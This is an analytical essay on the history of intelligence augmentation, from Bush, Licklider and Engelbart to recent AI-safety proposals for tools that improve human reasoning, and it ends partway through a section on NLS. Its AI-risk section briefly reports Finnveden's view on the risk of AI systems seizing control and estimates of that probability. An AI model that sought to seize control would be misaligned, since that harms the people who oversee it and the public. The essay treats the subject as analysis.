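# Intelligence augmentation and the AI safety proposals for tools that improve reasoning

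## What is intelligence augmentation, and why do people worried about AI risk want tools for reasoning?

Intelligence augmentation is the attempt to help people understand more and solve harder problems by improving their tools, methods and training, instead of having machines think for them. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea between the 1940s and the 1960s, when computers were rare and were used mostly for payrolls and ballistics. Since about 2024, researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have revived a version of it. They want to use today's AI to help people judge claims, forecast, make decisions and coordinate.

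One proposed tool is a browser layer that flags misleading sentences. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it "rhetoric highlighting". In a news article, a few sentences would carry a faint underline, or a colour showing the kind of trick, such as an exaggeration, a selective quotation, or a reference to a study that found something else. Hovering over a sentence would bring up a one-line explanation, and clicking would bring up the evidence. Writers could also run the software on their own drafts, as they would a spell-checker.

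The software would split the text into claims (including implied ones), fetch the relevant passages of any cited sources, run classifiers that look for particular rhetorical problems, and estimate how much each problem matters. It would then choose which flags to show, because flagging every line wouldn't help the reader. Forethought estimates the cost for someone who reads a page of 20 sentences every two minutes, or 600 sentences an hour. At five language model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies bill), an hour of reading would use 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, depending on the model. Forethought thinks five calls is probably too many, but the estimate still helps explain why it would start with high-stakes readers such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists, or with widely read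 articles, where one analysis can serve every reader.

Some existing software is already fairly close to the proposed tools. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents a browser extension that highlights fallacious passages, poses questions about them and offers a chat. Some users disliked it because it did not suit what they wanted from the text or how they tended to think.

The connection with catastrophe is indirect. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from writers who stop trying to mislead, and less from individual readers who avoid being fooled. It compares honesty to corruption, where a society can settle into a good or a bad condition and stay there. A lie stands out and gets investigated when most public statements are honest, but when lying is common, liars face few consequences and the lying continues. Forethought argues that in an honest society, unscrupulous actors have more trouble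 gaining power by manipulating what others believe, and the public can more easily see who is risking disaster. This is plausible, but it rests on the analogy and not on a case where a tool moved a society from one condition to the other. Forethought itself doubts the first step, writing that most people will not care enough to look for such tools.

### Augmentation and automation

A spreadsheet augments a manager's thinking when she uses it to work out how to cut her department's budget by a tenth. She can leave two posts vacant, see what that does to overtime, then put one post back and take the money from travel instead. After an hour she has a budget and a fair idea of where it is tight and which assumptions it depends on. A program that took the target and returned a finished budget would automate that thinking. It would save her the hour, and its budget might well be better than hers,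 but if the finance director asked what would happen if fuel prices went up, she would have to go back to the program for an answer.

Whether a tool augments a person's intelligence depends less on how much the machine computes (a spreadsheet does all the arithmetic) than on whether the person ends up understanding the result. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes a workshop of 56 researchers and designers in Yokohama, draws a similar distinction. It contrasts "process-oriented" support, where an AI system helps people past the difficulties in a task so that they can solve it themselves, with "end-to-end" support, where the system delivers the solution. People with process-oriented support reason forward to an answer, while those with end-to-end support reason backward from an answer they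 had no part in reaching and are at higher risk of relying on it too much. Tankelevitch and colleagues do not treat automation as a mistake in general. The case for keeping people involved is strongest when the task is unfamiliar, calls for complex decisions, or is something the person wants to learn.

Many tools, including the rhetoric layer, automate part of a person's reasoning and support the rest. The rhetoric layer detects fallacies automatically but leaves the reader to decide whether the author's point survives. Someone who reads its explanations may get better at spotting the same fallacies unaided, while someone who skips every underlined passage has handed the judgement over to the software. Whether the tool augments or replaces a reader's judgement therefore depends on how the reader uses it, and can't be determined from a description of the software alone.

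### Tools for thought and epistemic tools

A tool for thought is a system or medium, from writing and notation to software, meant to extend what its user can think. People who use the phrase disagree about how much a tool must do to qualify. *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, by the designer Maggie Appleton, compares three descriptions. Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, in 2019, wanted a context in which the user can have thoughts that were "formerly impossible for them". Douglas Engelbart, in 1962, wanted a means of increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. Alan Kay, in 1989, envisioned a medium whose use would change how a whole civilisation thinks.

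The manager's spreadsheet easily passes Engelbart's test. It passes Matuschak and Nielsen's only if she could never have reached the same thoughts with a paper ledger, however long she took. Kay's test isn't really about her. Tankelevitch and colleagues use a looser definition than any of these, which covers systems or methods that extend, support or augment cognition.

Appleton also complains that software companies now call note-taking apps "tools for thought." She argues that most of the things that clearly changed human thought, such as maps, Hindu-Arabic numerals and the scientific method, are practices and techniques that people pass on through culture, and are centuries older than the computer. She thinks a search for better tools for thought that looks only at software leaves out most of the successful examples.

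An epistemic tool has the narrower job of helping people find out what is true, whom to trust or what is likely to happen. *AI for epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines "epistemics" as how we make sense of the world and figure out what's true. Epistemic tools and tools for thought overlap, but neither group contains the other. Software for composing music may let a user think new thoughts without learning anything about the world. Conversely, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes "ambient superforecasting", which would let a user type in a question as if into a search engine and get back a probability as good as the best human forecasters would give. The user would learn something, but their own reasoning might not improve.

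The AI safety community commonly uses the terms "AI for epistemics" and "AI for human reasoning" for building AI systems and tools that improve human judgement. The Future of Life Foundation used the second term for its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a twelve-week programme in the summer of 2025 for people who wanted to build such tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, uses "AI for epistemics" to cover both getting AI systems to give answers that lead towards the truth and building tools that help users reason better themselves. Only the second activity is clearly augmentation, because the first could leave people with more true beliefs but less practice at forming them. A researcher whose main concern is that governments avoid a disaster might accept that trade-off.

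### The argument from AI risk

Forethought argues that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI progress, because foresight is very limited and events are getting faster. It compares the situation to a crew that lands on an unknown planet and opens the airlock to find out whether there is air.

The argument also includes a claim about the people in charge. The Future of Life Foundation worries that under fast change and high stakes, leaders may be disoriented, misread the situation or fail to coordinate on what has to be done. Lukas Finnveden started listing possible projects in January 2024 in *Project ideas*, which aimed to increase the chance of "great epistemic assistance" from AI. That August, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, he wrote that most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from "unforced errors". In his view, nearly all powerful people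 want to avoid this outcome, but many of them underestimate the danger. He wrote that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people would come to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's estimate, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. But it shows how much the argument depends on the premise that bad judgement is the main source of danger. If that is true, better judgement could remove a large share of the danger even without a new technical method for controlling AI.

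The next claim is that AI systems available soon could help. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) divides the task into anticipating a challenge, coordinating on a strategy and carrying it out, and proposes applications for each stage. Forecasting systems would help with the first. For the second, it suggests automated negotiation, which might find agreements that rival laboratories or nations would prefer to a race, and verification tools that would let each side trust the other to comply. Its proposals for the third include automating AI safety research, which is not intelligence augmentation, so the agenda as a whole is broader.

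Forethought largely agrees that companies will build these tools anyway because they are useful, and finds it hard to imagine that extra effort could bring an important application forward by decades. The effort might gain a few weeks or months, and perhaps years for applications with little commercial appeal. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses. People can also start building such tools on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require many parties to agree. Forethought concluded in March 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should already be focusing on this work.

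The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that disasters result from a lack of knowledge. Two rivals may both see the danger clearly and race anyway, because each expects the other to. Better forecasts would not help them, which is presumably why the list includes tools for negotiation and verification. Finnveden also observes that political and self-serving incentives already make people's beliefs less accurate than the available evidence would allow, and that these incentives will not automatically go away. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it. The conclusion therefore holds only if the tools are accurate, the people whose decisions matter use them, and the harm from misuse stays smaller than the gain. About sixty years of experience with earlier tools provides evidence on whether people will use them.

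### From the memex to the safety agendas

Vannevar Bush, who coordinated the war work of some six thousand American scientists, argued in *As We May Think* (1945) that researchers could no longer find time to grasp the findings of thousands of colleagues. Important results were lost among the rest, as Mendel's laws of genetics had been for a generation. As a remedy, he imagined a machine called the memex, in which a person would keep all their books, records and letters. Its essential feature was "associative indexing", which would let the owner tie any two items together so that one would call up the other. Bush thought machines could take over repetitive thought, but he saw "no mechanical substitute" for mature thought. He also noted that business had paid for the development of adding machines, while machines for advanced analysis had no large market because so few people needed them.

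The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had a larger worry. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding," he wrote in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), and it was getting out of hand. Watt's steam engine had let a worker direct far more power than his muscles supplied, an advance the Romans could not have matched by breeding stronger slaves. Ashby wanted the same for intellect. He defined intelligence as selecting a right answer from many possible ones, and he argued that a small selection can set off a large one. A man who chooses between two plumbers makes a selection of one bit. His secretary, who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes one of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). People could likewise specify a goal, say fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine coupled to the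 economy would reject one arrangement after another until it found one that met the goal and stayed stable. They would have their answer but might understand the economy no better than before, so despite its name, Ashby's amplifier belongs with the program that returns the budget.

The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Bush describes the memex |
| 1956 | Ashby publishes his design for an intelligence amplifier |
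| 1960 | The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider proposes a close partnership of people and computers, "man-computer symbiosis" |
| 1962 | Engelbart sets out a programme for "augmenting human intellect" |
| 1970s and 1980s | Kay and others at the Xerox PARC laboratory develop the foundations of the personal computer |
| About 2017 to 2019 | Nielsen and Matuschak revive the older ambition as "tools for thought" |
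| 2024 | Finnveden lists projects on AI and epistemics |
| 2025 | Forethought argues for AI tools against existential risk; the Future of Life Foundation announces its fellowship |
| 2026 | Forethought presents its design sketches as a series |

A table like this suggests that the earlier entries influenced the later ones, and citations, working relationships and first-hand recollections document some of that influence. Licklider got "fired up" about Bush's idea of a new kind of library, according to Rheingold (1985), a history of the people behind the personal computer. Rheingold also says that the founders of artificial intelligence wanted to replace the scientist, while Licklider wanted to give the scientist an assistant. Appleton adds that many later thinkers in the movement cite Bush's essay as a key influence, and that most of the movement's major figures worked together or had an acquaintance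 in common.

Resemblance between two tools is weaker evidence that one influenced the other. Fifteen years before Forethought's sketch, *Highlighting Disputed Claims on the Web*, by Ennals, Trushkowsky and Agosta, described Dispute Finder, a browser extension that highlights phrases on a page when they resemble claims that other sources dispute. Clicking a phrase brings up articles that support other points of view. The rhetoric layer closely resembles this tool, but the precedent Forethought names is Community Notes, the system on the social network X by which users attach context to misleading posts, and it does not mention Dispute Finder. Two groups who want readers to notice doubtful claims in a browser will quite likely both think of highlighting them, so the resemblance alone cannot show that anyone at Forethought learned from Dispute Finder or knew how its users had responded to it.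 The missing citation does not prove that Forethought worked independently either, since people also pick up ideas from products and conversation.

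## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose, and how was it meant to work?

Engelbart acknowledged his debt to Licklider in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). Listing the earlier work closest to his own, he called Bush's essay one of the most directly stimulating pieces and credited Licklider with the most general clear case for bringing in the modern computer. According to the Computer History Museum, Licklider's protégé Bob Taylor funded Engelbart's research, first from NASA and then from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

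Licklider wanted computers to take over the clerical work that goes with thinking. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, wanted to redesign the whole way a trained person works, with the computer as one part of the design.

### Licklider's study of his own working day

Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of mental work, like those factories made of manual labour, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he himself did during his working hours as a technical worker (Licklider, 1960, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*).

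Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, though he could see what a graph meant as soon as it was finished. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to find out what he wanted to know.

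The 85 per cent figure is a rough impression. Licklider knew that a sample of one was inadequate, and he kept a less detailed record than he had planned because it was taking up so much of his time. He hoped his habits weren't typical but feared they were. Whatever the exact figure, he also noticed that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. If other researchers choose problems the same way, a machine that did the clerical work would speed up their existing projects and also lead them to take on different ones.

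Licklider gave people the first and last parts of the work. They would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), form hypotheses, ask questions, decide what counts as a good answer and judge what the machine produced. They would also deal with very unlikely events, which a programmer cannot foresee one by one but which together are too probable to ignore. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, convert measurements and plot graphs however the person asked. It could also use simple statistics to evaluate a proposed course of action. Licklider would have roughly specified the six experiments, and the machine would have converted the figures and drawn the curves. He would still have interpreted the curves himself.

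The computers of the time could not work like this, because they needed the whole problem stated in advance. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. He formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. By the time he gets the results, a 20-foot sheet of paper that only suggests a tactic to simulate, the battle is over. Many scientific problems present the same difficulty on a slower timescale, since people often learn what to ask by trying something and seeing where it goes wrong. Licklider wanted the computer to take part while the person was still forming the question.

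Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms that live in close union and depend on each other. He distinguished this kind of partnership between people and computers from two other arrangements. In older machinery, the person supplied all the direction and the mechanical parts extended an arm or an eye. In some of the large military control systems of the 1950s, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so operators did the remaining work. The people in such a system, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped".

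### What the partnership needed

A large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Many users would have to share it, through an arrangement called time-sharing that engineers were then developing. Licklider pictured "thinking centers", ten or fifteen years ahead, that would also do the work of a library. Communication lines would connect them to one another and to individual users, who would share the cost.

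Storage was a harder problem, because holding any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Licklider therefore expected computers to store the numerical results and the references, while the books stayed on the shelves. He also wanted people to be able to retrieve an item by name or by pattern without searching the whole memory. He thought Edward Fredkin's "trie" memory was one promising scheme. It stores a name one letter at a time, and each letter leads to the place where the next one is stored, so names that begin alike share the same path until they diverge. Someone who looks for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

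Licklider thought that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to his proposal. People instruct a computer by specifying each step, but they usually instruct each other by specifying a goal and leaving the steps open. He saw two ways to let a computer accept goals. Programmers could write software that finds its own procedure, which had so far been demonstrated only in principle, or they could write many small routines that a user would call by name and combine like words in a sentence. Licklider thought the small routines would arrive sooner, but few people were working on them because no existing computer could have made good use of them.

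Finally, the person and the machine needed a common surface to write on. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk on which a researcher could sketch a rough graph or table and have the computer redraw it accurately, and a large wall display for teams who shared control of several vehicles. He also considered speech recognition. A useful system would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and specialists agreed that nobody could build one yet, although several organisations were willing to try under a five-year contract.

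The interest in speech came largely from the belief that one could hardly take a general or a company president away from work "to teach him to type", as Licklider put it. If top decision makers were ever to use computers directly, they might have to do it by speaking. Licklider doubted that a company president would bother, because business moves slowly enough for briefings and computer specialists could use the machine on the president's behalf. But a military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision, and Licklider was sure that such a person would use a reliable speech system if one existed. So he expected busy people to adopt a tool only under severe time pressure, and he expected engineers to make it usable without training.

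### The interim

Licklider did not think the partnership would last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what people then thought only it could do. One program of the time already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and made similar mistakes. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

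Licklider's case for symbiosis rested on the years before that happened. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. By that estimate, there were perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind.

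The wide range matters to anyone deciding whether to build such tools, because a system that takes five years to develop, and more years to learn, is hardly worth building if the interim lasts ten years but well worth building if it lasts 500. Licklider gave no method for predicting how long the interim would last, and the only estimate he cited came from the study group. He also didn't say what people would contribute once machines could form hypotheses and judge results better than they could. He based his division of labour on what people and machines were each good at in 1960, and he expected machines to become good at more things.

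### Engelbart's H-LAM/T system

Engelbart started from the observation that the complexity of people's problems was growing faster than the population or the economy, and that solutions were needed ever more urgently. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. A person might understand a situation faster or better, get a useful grasp of one that had been beyond them altogether, or find a solution where none had seemed possible. He had in mind diplomats, lawyers, designers and scientists, whose problems might last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted "a way of life" in which hunches and trial and error would be used alongside good notation and powerful electronics, rather than a set of isolated clever tricks.

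Engelbart argued that everyone who functions in a modern society is already augmented. He attributed what we call a person's ability to a combination he named H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. For example, Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of Engelbart's report, asks the reader to multiply 427 by 784. This is hard to do mentally but easy on paper. Nielsen finds this strange, since the only additions are some wood pulp and a stick of graphite.

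The pencil and paper are the artifacts, the physical objects that a person uses to handle things or symbols. They would be little help without language, by which Engelbart meant both the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Here the language is the decimal numerals, in which the 7 in 784 stands for seven hundred because of its position. The methodology is long multiplication, which here means multiplying 427 by 4, 80 and 700 to get 1,708, 34,160 and 298,900, then adding those results to get 334,768. Training is the years of school practice that make the procedure quick and reliable. A child who has paper but no training can't do the sum, and even a trained adult would find it hard with nothing to write on.

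Engelbart concluded that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. He had initially rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he had no plan to make anyone natively cleverer, but he accepted it on this understanding. He also concluded that nobody can judge a new artifact in isolation, because its value depends on the procedures people build around it. A laboratory that improves only its equipment, and not its language, methods or training, has worked on one of the system's four parts.

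The person's understanding remains central to this scheme. Engelbart assumed that the key decision that solves a problem comes from the state of the person's "mental structure", his term for whatever organisation of images and concepts in the mind gives a person understanding. Everything the system did beforehand served to develop that structure until the person could make the decision. He did not claim to know how this development happens. It might be like growing a garden, where one provides good conditions and waits, drilling a basketball team, or assembling a machine from exact parts. He had no theory to choose between these, so he thought research on augmentation would have to proceed by experiment.

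### How a small change reorganises the work above it

People combine small abilities into larger ones. To write a memo, someone plans it, develops the material, composes sentences, produces a copy and distributes it. Each of these steps consists of smaller ones, down to the strokes of a pencil, and writing the memo may itself be a step in organising a committee or changing a policy. Engelbart called this a hierarchy of capabilities. He used an imaginary typewriter to show what happens when something near the bottom changes.

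The machine prints ordinary letters with invisible codes in the ink. When the writer runs an attached stylus along a printed line, the machine automatically types that line again. Besides saving some retyping, this lets her write a first draft in whatever order the thoughts come, then make a reordered draft from the pieces. She can follow a more tangled line of thought because she can easily untangle it later. If her working notes are easy to update, she may also start keeping special files to use in everything she writes, which would have been too much trouble before. With those files, she can manage still more complicated projects.

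The effects also run from complex methods down to simple skills. A new way of organising a project may call for a minor skill that the writer always had but never needed, such as devising short labels for paragraphs. Engelbart thought that a person could spend a long time working through the consequences of this one machine. Its benefit would therefore be hard to measure in the first week, when the writer was still working in the old way and only retyping less.

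Engelbart made a similar claim about whole cultures, which he called the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect both a culture's language and its capacity for effective intellectual work. Tools would then influence thought both directly and through language.

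To support this, Engelbart described a progression in four stages. People first learned to think in concepts without words. For example, someone who lets a door swing might picture the person behind carrying hot coffee and pastries, and shoot out an arm to stop it. People then learned to let symbols stand for concepts, so a shepherd could remember the number 27 without recalling the face of every sheep. Next they put the symbols outside their heads, using a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth stage, which Engelbart wanted to bring about, a computer would arrange, store and transform the symbols before the user's eyes. He thought nobody could foresee what ideas this would produce, just as people without writing could not have foreseen long division or the card file.

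### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart wanted evidence for the hypothesis but did not have the kind of computer it required, so he made an existing tool worse by fastening a pencil to a brick. He reasoned that people with brains like ours might have evolved in a world where the neatest writing instrument was as clumsy for them as a brick is for us.

The test sentence was "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization", and the printed edition of *Augmenting Human Intellect* records how long it took.

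| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds |

The brick roughly tripled the time handwriting took, and even large, hurried letters took twice as long. Writing the passage a second time tired the arm. Engelbart inferred from this what a civilisation with no better writing tool might have been like. Its commerce and government would probably have kept records in a very different form, so society would have developed differently. Fewer people would probably have bothered to write out a long calculation or a careful argument. The written symbols would probably have changed so that they took less movement to write.

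The brick experiment measured only the speed of writing one short sentence. Engelbart inferred the rest, about thought and civilisation, and claimed only that the experiment gave "a little intuitive substantiation" of his hypothesis. Ted Nelson, who coined the word hypertext, admired the brick as a way of explaining the idea to outsiders, but observed in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974) that Engelbart needed it because he could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself.

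The report also describes an imaginary pocket device that would show a one-paragraph definition from an unabridged dictionary in less than three seconds. Engelbart asked how vocabulary, schooling and the management of organisations would change if everyone carried one. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version published as a book chapter, leaves out the brick but keeps the pocket device. Most adults in rich countries now carry a phone that does this and far more, so researchers could in principle check his guesses against what happened.

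### The augmented architect

Engelbart's worked example is an architect who designs a building on a steep hillside. He sits at a screen about three feet across and controls it with a pointer and a small keyboard. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", already holds the survey data. When the architect points at two spots on the site, the clerk displays the distance and the difference in height between them. When he marks where he wants to dig, an excavation appears in the hillside. He enters a six-inch floor slab and eight-foot concrete walls, looks at the result, consults a catalogue through the clerk, and revises some of the design.

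As the architect works, he keeps lists of specifications and of things to come back to. The lists grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design. He checks whether sunlight reflected from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will do so between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He then follows each future occupant through a typical day to see how the doors swing and where people will get in each other's way.

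The clerk does a great deal of calculation but doesn't propose the design. The architect finishes with a design and knows in detail why it is the way it is, as the manager does with her spreadsheet. He can also pass on his reasoning, because another architect, the builder or the client can load the tape into their own machine, explore the design and attach notes for whoever comes next.

Very little of this was affordable in 1962. A display cost between $20,000 and $60,000. It could show only about 800 lines from top to bottom, so even a screen three feet across would not have held as much readable text as a journal page. The fastest computer memory cost between 60 cents and $1.50 per character, so storing a typed page of 2,000 characters would have taken $1,200 to $3,000 worth of memory. Engelbart expected prices to fall and, like Licklider, expected users to share a computer. Most requests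 would take a few thousandths of a second, so one computer could serve many people without long waits.

### Co-evolution and bootstrapping

Engelbart thought people normally adopt new tools and habits in small steps. A manufacturer brings out a slightly better typewriter, buyers adjust the way they work a little, and after some years enough of them have changed for someone to sell a more radical machine. People who might benefit from a radical tool do not ask for it, because they have no use for it with their present methods. He believed a research programme could speed this up by developing tools and working methods together and testing the combinations. Competitive professionals who saw the results would want the same equipment, and their demand would create a market for it.

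Engelbart and his followers call this co-evolution, and it affects how one should test a tool. If volunteers use unfamiliar software for only an hour, the test shows how well it works with their old habits. To learn what the software can do, somebody has to use it long enough to develop new ones.

Engelbart proposed that researchers developing ways to augment human intellect should apply them to their own work. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the researchers' improved effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He chose computer programming as the first task to improve, which fits this strategy because his group would have to do a great deal of programming to build everything else. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his work, calls this the bootstrap approach, in which research teams use their results to improve how they do their own research. The institute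 expects "compound returns" from investment in the ability to improve.

In later work Engelbart divided an organisation's activities into three levels, A, B and C. The A activity is the organisation's ordinary work, such as treating patients in a hospital. The B activity improves that work, for example by introducing a better way to hand over patients between shifts. The C activity improves how the hospital makes such improvements. For example, the hospital might agree with nine others to test new handover methods in parallel and share the results, so that each learns in one year what would have taken it ten alone. Bootstrapping means putting extra effort into C, on the theory that a gain there speeds up every later gain in B, which in turn speeds up gains in A.

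Whether the returns compound depends on how hard each new improvement is to find. Suppose every round of research makes the researchers 10 per cent more effective. After seven rounds they are nearly twice as effective as at the start, and each round adds more than the last. Now suppose the first round gives 10 per cent, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, because the team made the easy improvements first. Their total gain will never exceed about 21 per cent. Engelbart's advice to take the quickest gains first makes some decline likely. He expected new tools to open up possibilities faster than the old ones ran out. That could be right, but he had no measurements to show it.

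### The 1968 demonstration

By the late 1960s Engelbart had a laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center, and a working system called NLS (oN-Line System). His staff used it every day for their own work, as the bootstrapping plan required. Each workstation had a television display, a typewriter keyboard, a mouse, and a handset with five keys that the user pressed in combinations, like chords on a piano. A single time-shared computer served all the workstations.

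In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computer conference in San Francisco. The engineer Charles Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, remembers an hour and a half of live video in which Engelbart worked with text and graphics on the screen. Irby was "completely blown away". According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the audience saw interactive computing for individuals and groups, with linked documents and a network, when most programmers still handed in their work and waited for the results.

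The demonstration proved that the equipment could work, six years after Engelbart had described it with an imaginary architect. It could not prove his main claim, that people who used such a system would solve harder problems. The person at the keyboard had spent years designing the system and had prepared the material himself, so the audience could not tell how a lawyer or a diplomat would get on with it. (Users outside the laboratory later found NLS hard going.)

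### Where the two proposals differ

Licklider asked which parts of intellectual work a machine could take over. He hoped to fit the machine to people as they are, with handwriting, speech and instructions in the form of goals, so that they would have little to learn. He would not, for example, take a general away from his work to learn typing. Engelbart asked what a person could become capable of with new equipment and new habits, and he was willing to demand a good deal of practice. Users in his laboratory learned to type chords with five keys. He allowed that some research might have to rule out extensive retraining, while other projects might accept "years of special training". He also thought a very powerful system was possible without speech recognition.

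People will readily take up a tool that closely fits their present habits, but they may only do the same things faster. A tool that requires new habits might change what they can do, if they persist long enough to learn it. Licklider seems to have taken the difficulty of learning new habits seriously, since he expected executives to leave the computer to specialists. Engelbart relied on competitive people to make the effort once they had seen what they could gain.

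They also differ on group work, though less sharply than later accounts suggest. The framework in Engelbart's 1962 report starts from one person. When he traced the development of symbols, he expressly set aside the value of cooperation through speech and writing, and he described another engineer's plans for larger bodies of people as less personal than his own initial goal. Later accounts give the group more prominence. The Doug Engelbart Institute presents his aim as augmenting "our collective human intellect", and traces it to his 1950 decision to devote his career to helping people with the world's hardest problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* includes shared work over a network among the ideas of 1962. Collaboration did become central to his laboratory, and the architect's annotated tape hints at it. Licklider had already proposed a network of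 thinking centres and a wall display for teams. The main difference is that Engelbart went on to treat a group's shared methods as something to redesign along with its machines, while Licklider's paper deals with the equipment a team would look at.

Licklider expected the need for people to end eventually, though he was vague about when. Engelbart set no end date and expected people and their tools to keep improving together. He wrote that the development of "artificial intelligence" had been under way for centuries, meaning the accumulation of language, tools and methods.

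### Do better tools raise thought without limit?

Engelbart expected improvements to continue until dozens of disciplines, from engineering to the social sciences, had nothing more to contribute. He saw no particular reason why gains in a person's intellectual effectiveness should not compare with the gains in travel since horses and sailing ships. He also thought that people's effectiveness was unlikely to be limited by their intelligence. His demonstration with a pencil tied to a brick supports these large claims less than it seems to.

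Suppose a writer needs 60 seconds to think of a sentence and then has to write it down. By Engelbart's timings, the whole job takes 125 seconds with the brick, 80 with an ordinary pencil and 67 with a typewriter. An instrument that wrote instantly would still leave the 60 seconds of thinking, because even a perfect tool removes only the delay in its own part of the process. But there is no limit to how much a heavier brick could slow the writer down, so a bad enough tool can ruin any process that depends on it.

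The same reasoning applies to the 85 per cent of his time that Licklider spent on preparation. If a machine did the preparation ten times faster than he could, he would finish the same research about four times as fast. If it did the preparation instantly, he would be a little under seven times as fast. Both would be large gains, but faster preparation could not take him beyond that, because his actual thinking would still take the other 15 per cent of the original time.

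Engelbart's hierarchy is a good reply to this, because the calculation assumes that people will keep doing the same task in the same way, and he expected them to reorganise it. Paper lets people replace mental multiplication with a written method that would otherwise overload their memory. Nielsen follows his first sum with a product of two nine-digit numbers, and paper makes that manageable too. Likewise, if clerical effort was deciding which problems Licklider attempted, removing it would change the problems, and measuring only speed would miss the most important part of the gain. Better tools have sometimes greatly expanded what people can think, and the brick was an unnecessarily weak argument for this. But paper and numerals are successes picked from a long history, so we can't infer from them how many more tools of that quality remain to be found.

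The table of timings also shows that the typewriter was nearly three times as fast as handwriting, which is close to the margin by which handwriting beat the brick. If writing speed strongly affected reasoning, people who typed should have reasoned noticeably better than people who wrote by hand. Offices had used typewriters for decades by 1962, but Engelbart offered no evidence of such a difference. He could have answered that a draft typed on an ordinary typewriter is as hard to rearrange as a handwritten one, which is why his imaginary typewriter can copy passages. That answer seems reasonable, but the experiment with the brick measured only speed.

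Engelbart's framework also implies a limit, because every process in an H-LAM/T system consists ultimately of things the person does and things the artifacts do, and some of the person's basic abilities cannot be usefully changed. Engelbart noted, for instance, that a shorthand for giving commands to a computer can be as powerful as its designer likes, up to the user's "ability to learn and to use" it. Designers can get past such a limit by having the machine perform more of the person's steps. The system may then solve harder problems while the person understands less of how it solved them, and each such change brings the end of Licklider's interim closer.

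## Why did Engelbart's system not spread when its parts did?

By 1969 Engelbart's laboratory had a working system, NLS, used mainly by its own staff of about 30. Over the next fifteen years the laboratory looked for outside users, lost its main funder and several of the engineers who had built NLS, and became part of a company that another company then bought. Meanwhile the mouse, windows and on-screen editing became ordinary features of office computers, but most people who used them never learned the methods that Engelbart thought would make them valuable.

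### What a newcomer had to learn

The strangest part of the equipment was the keyset, a five-key handset at each NLS workstation. It had 31 possible key combinations, 26 of which stood for letters (Engelbart 1973). It was slower than a typewriter keyboard for long stretches of text, but users could type with one hand, keep the other on the mouse, and never have to look away from the screen.

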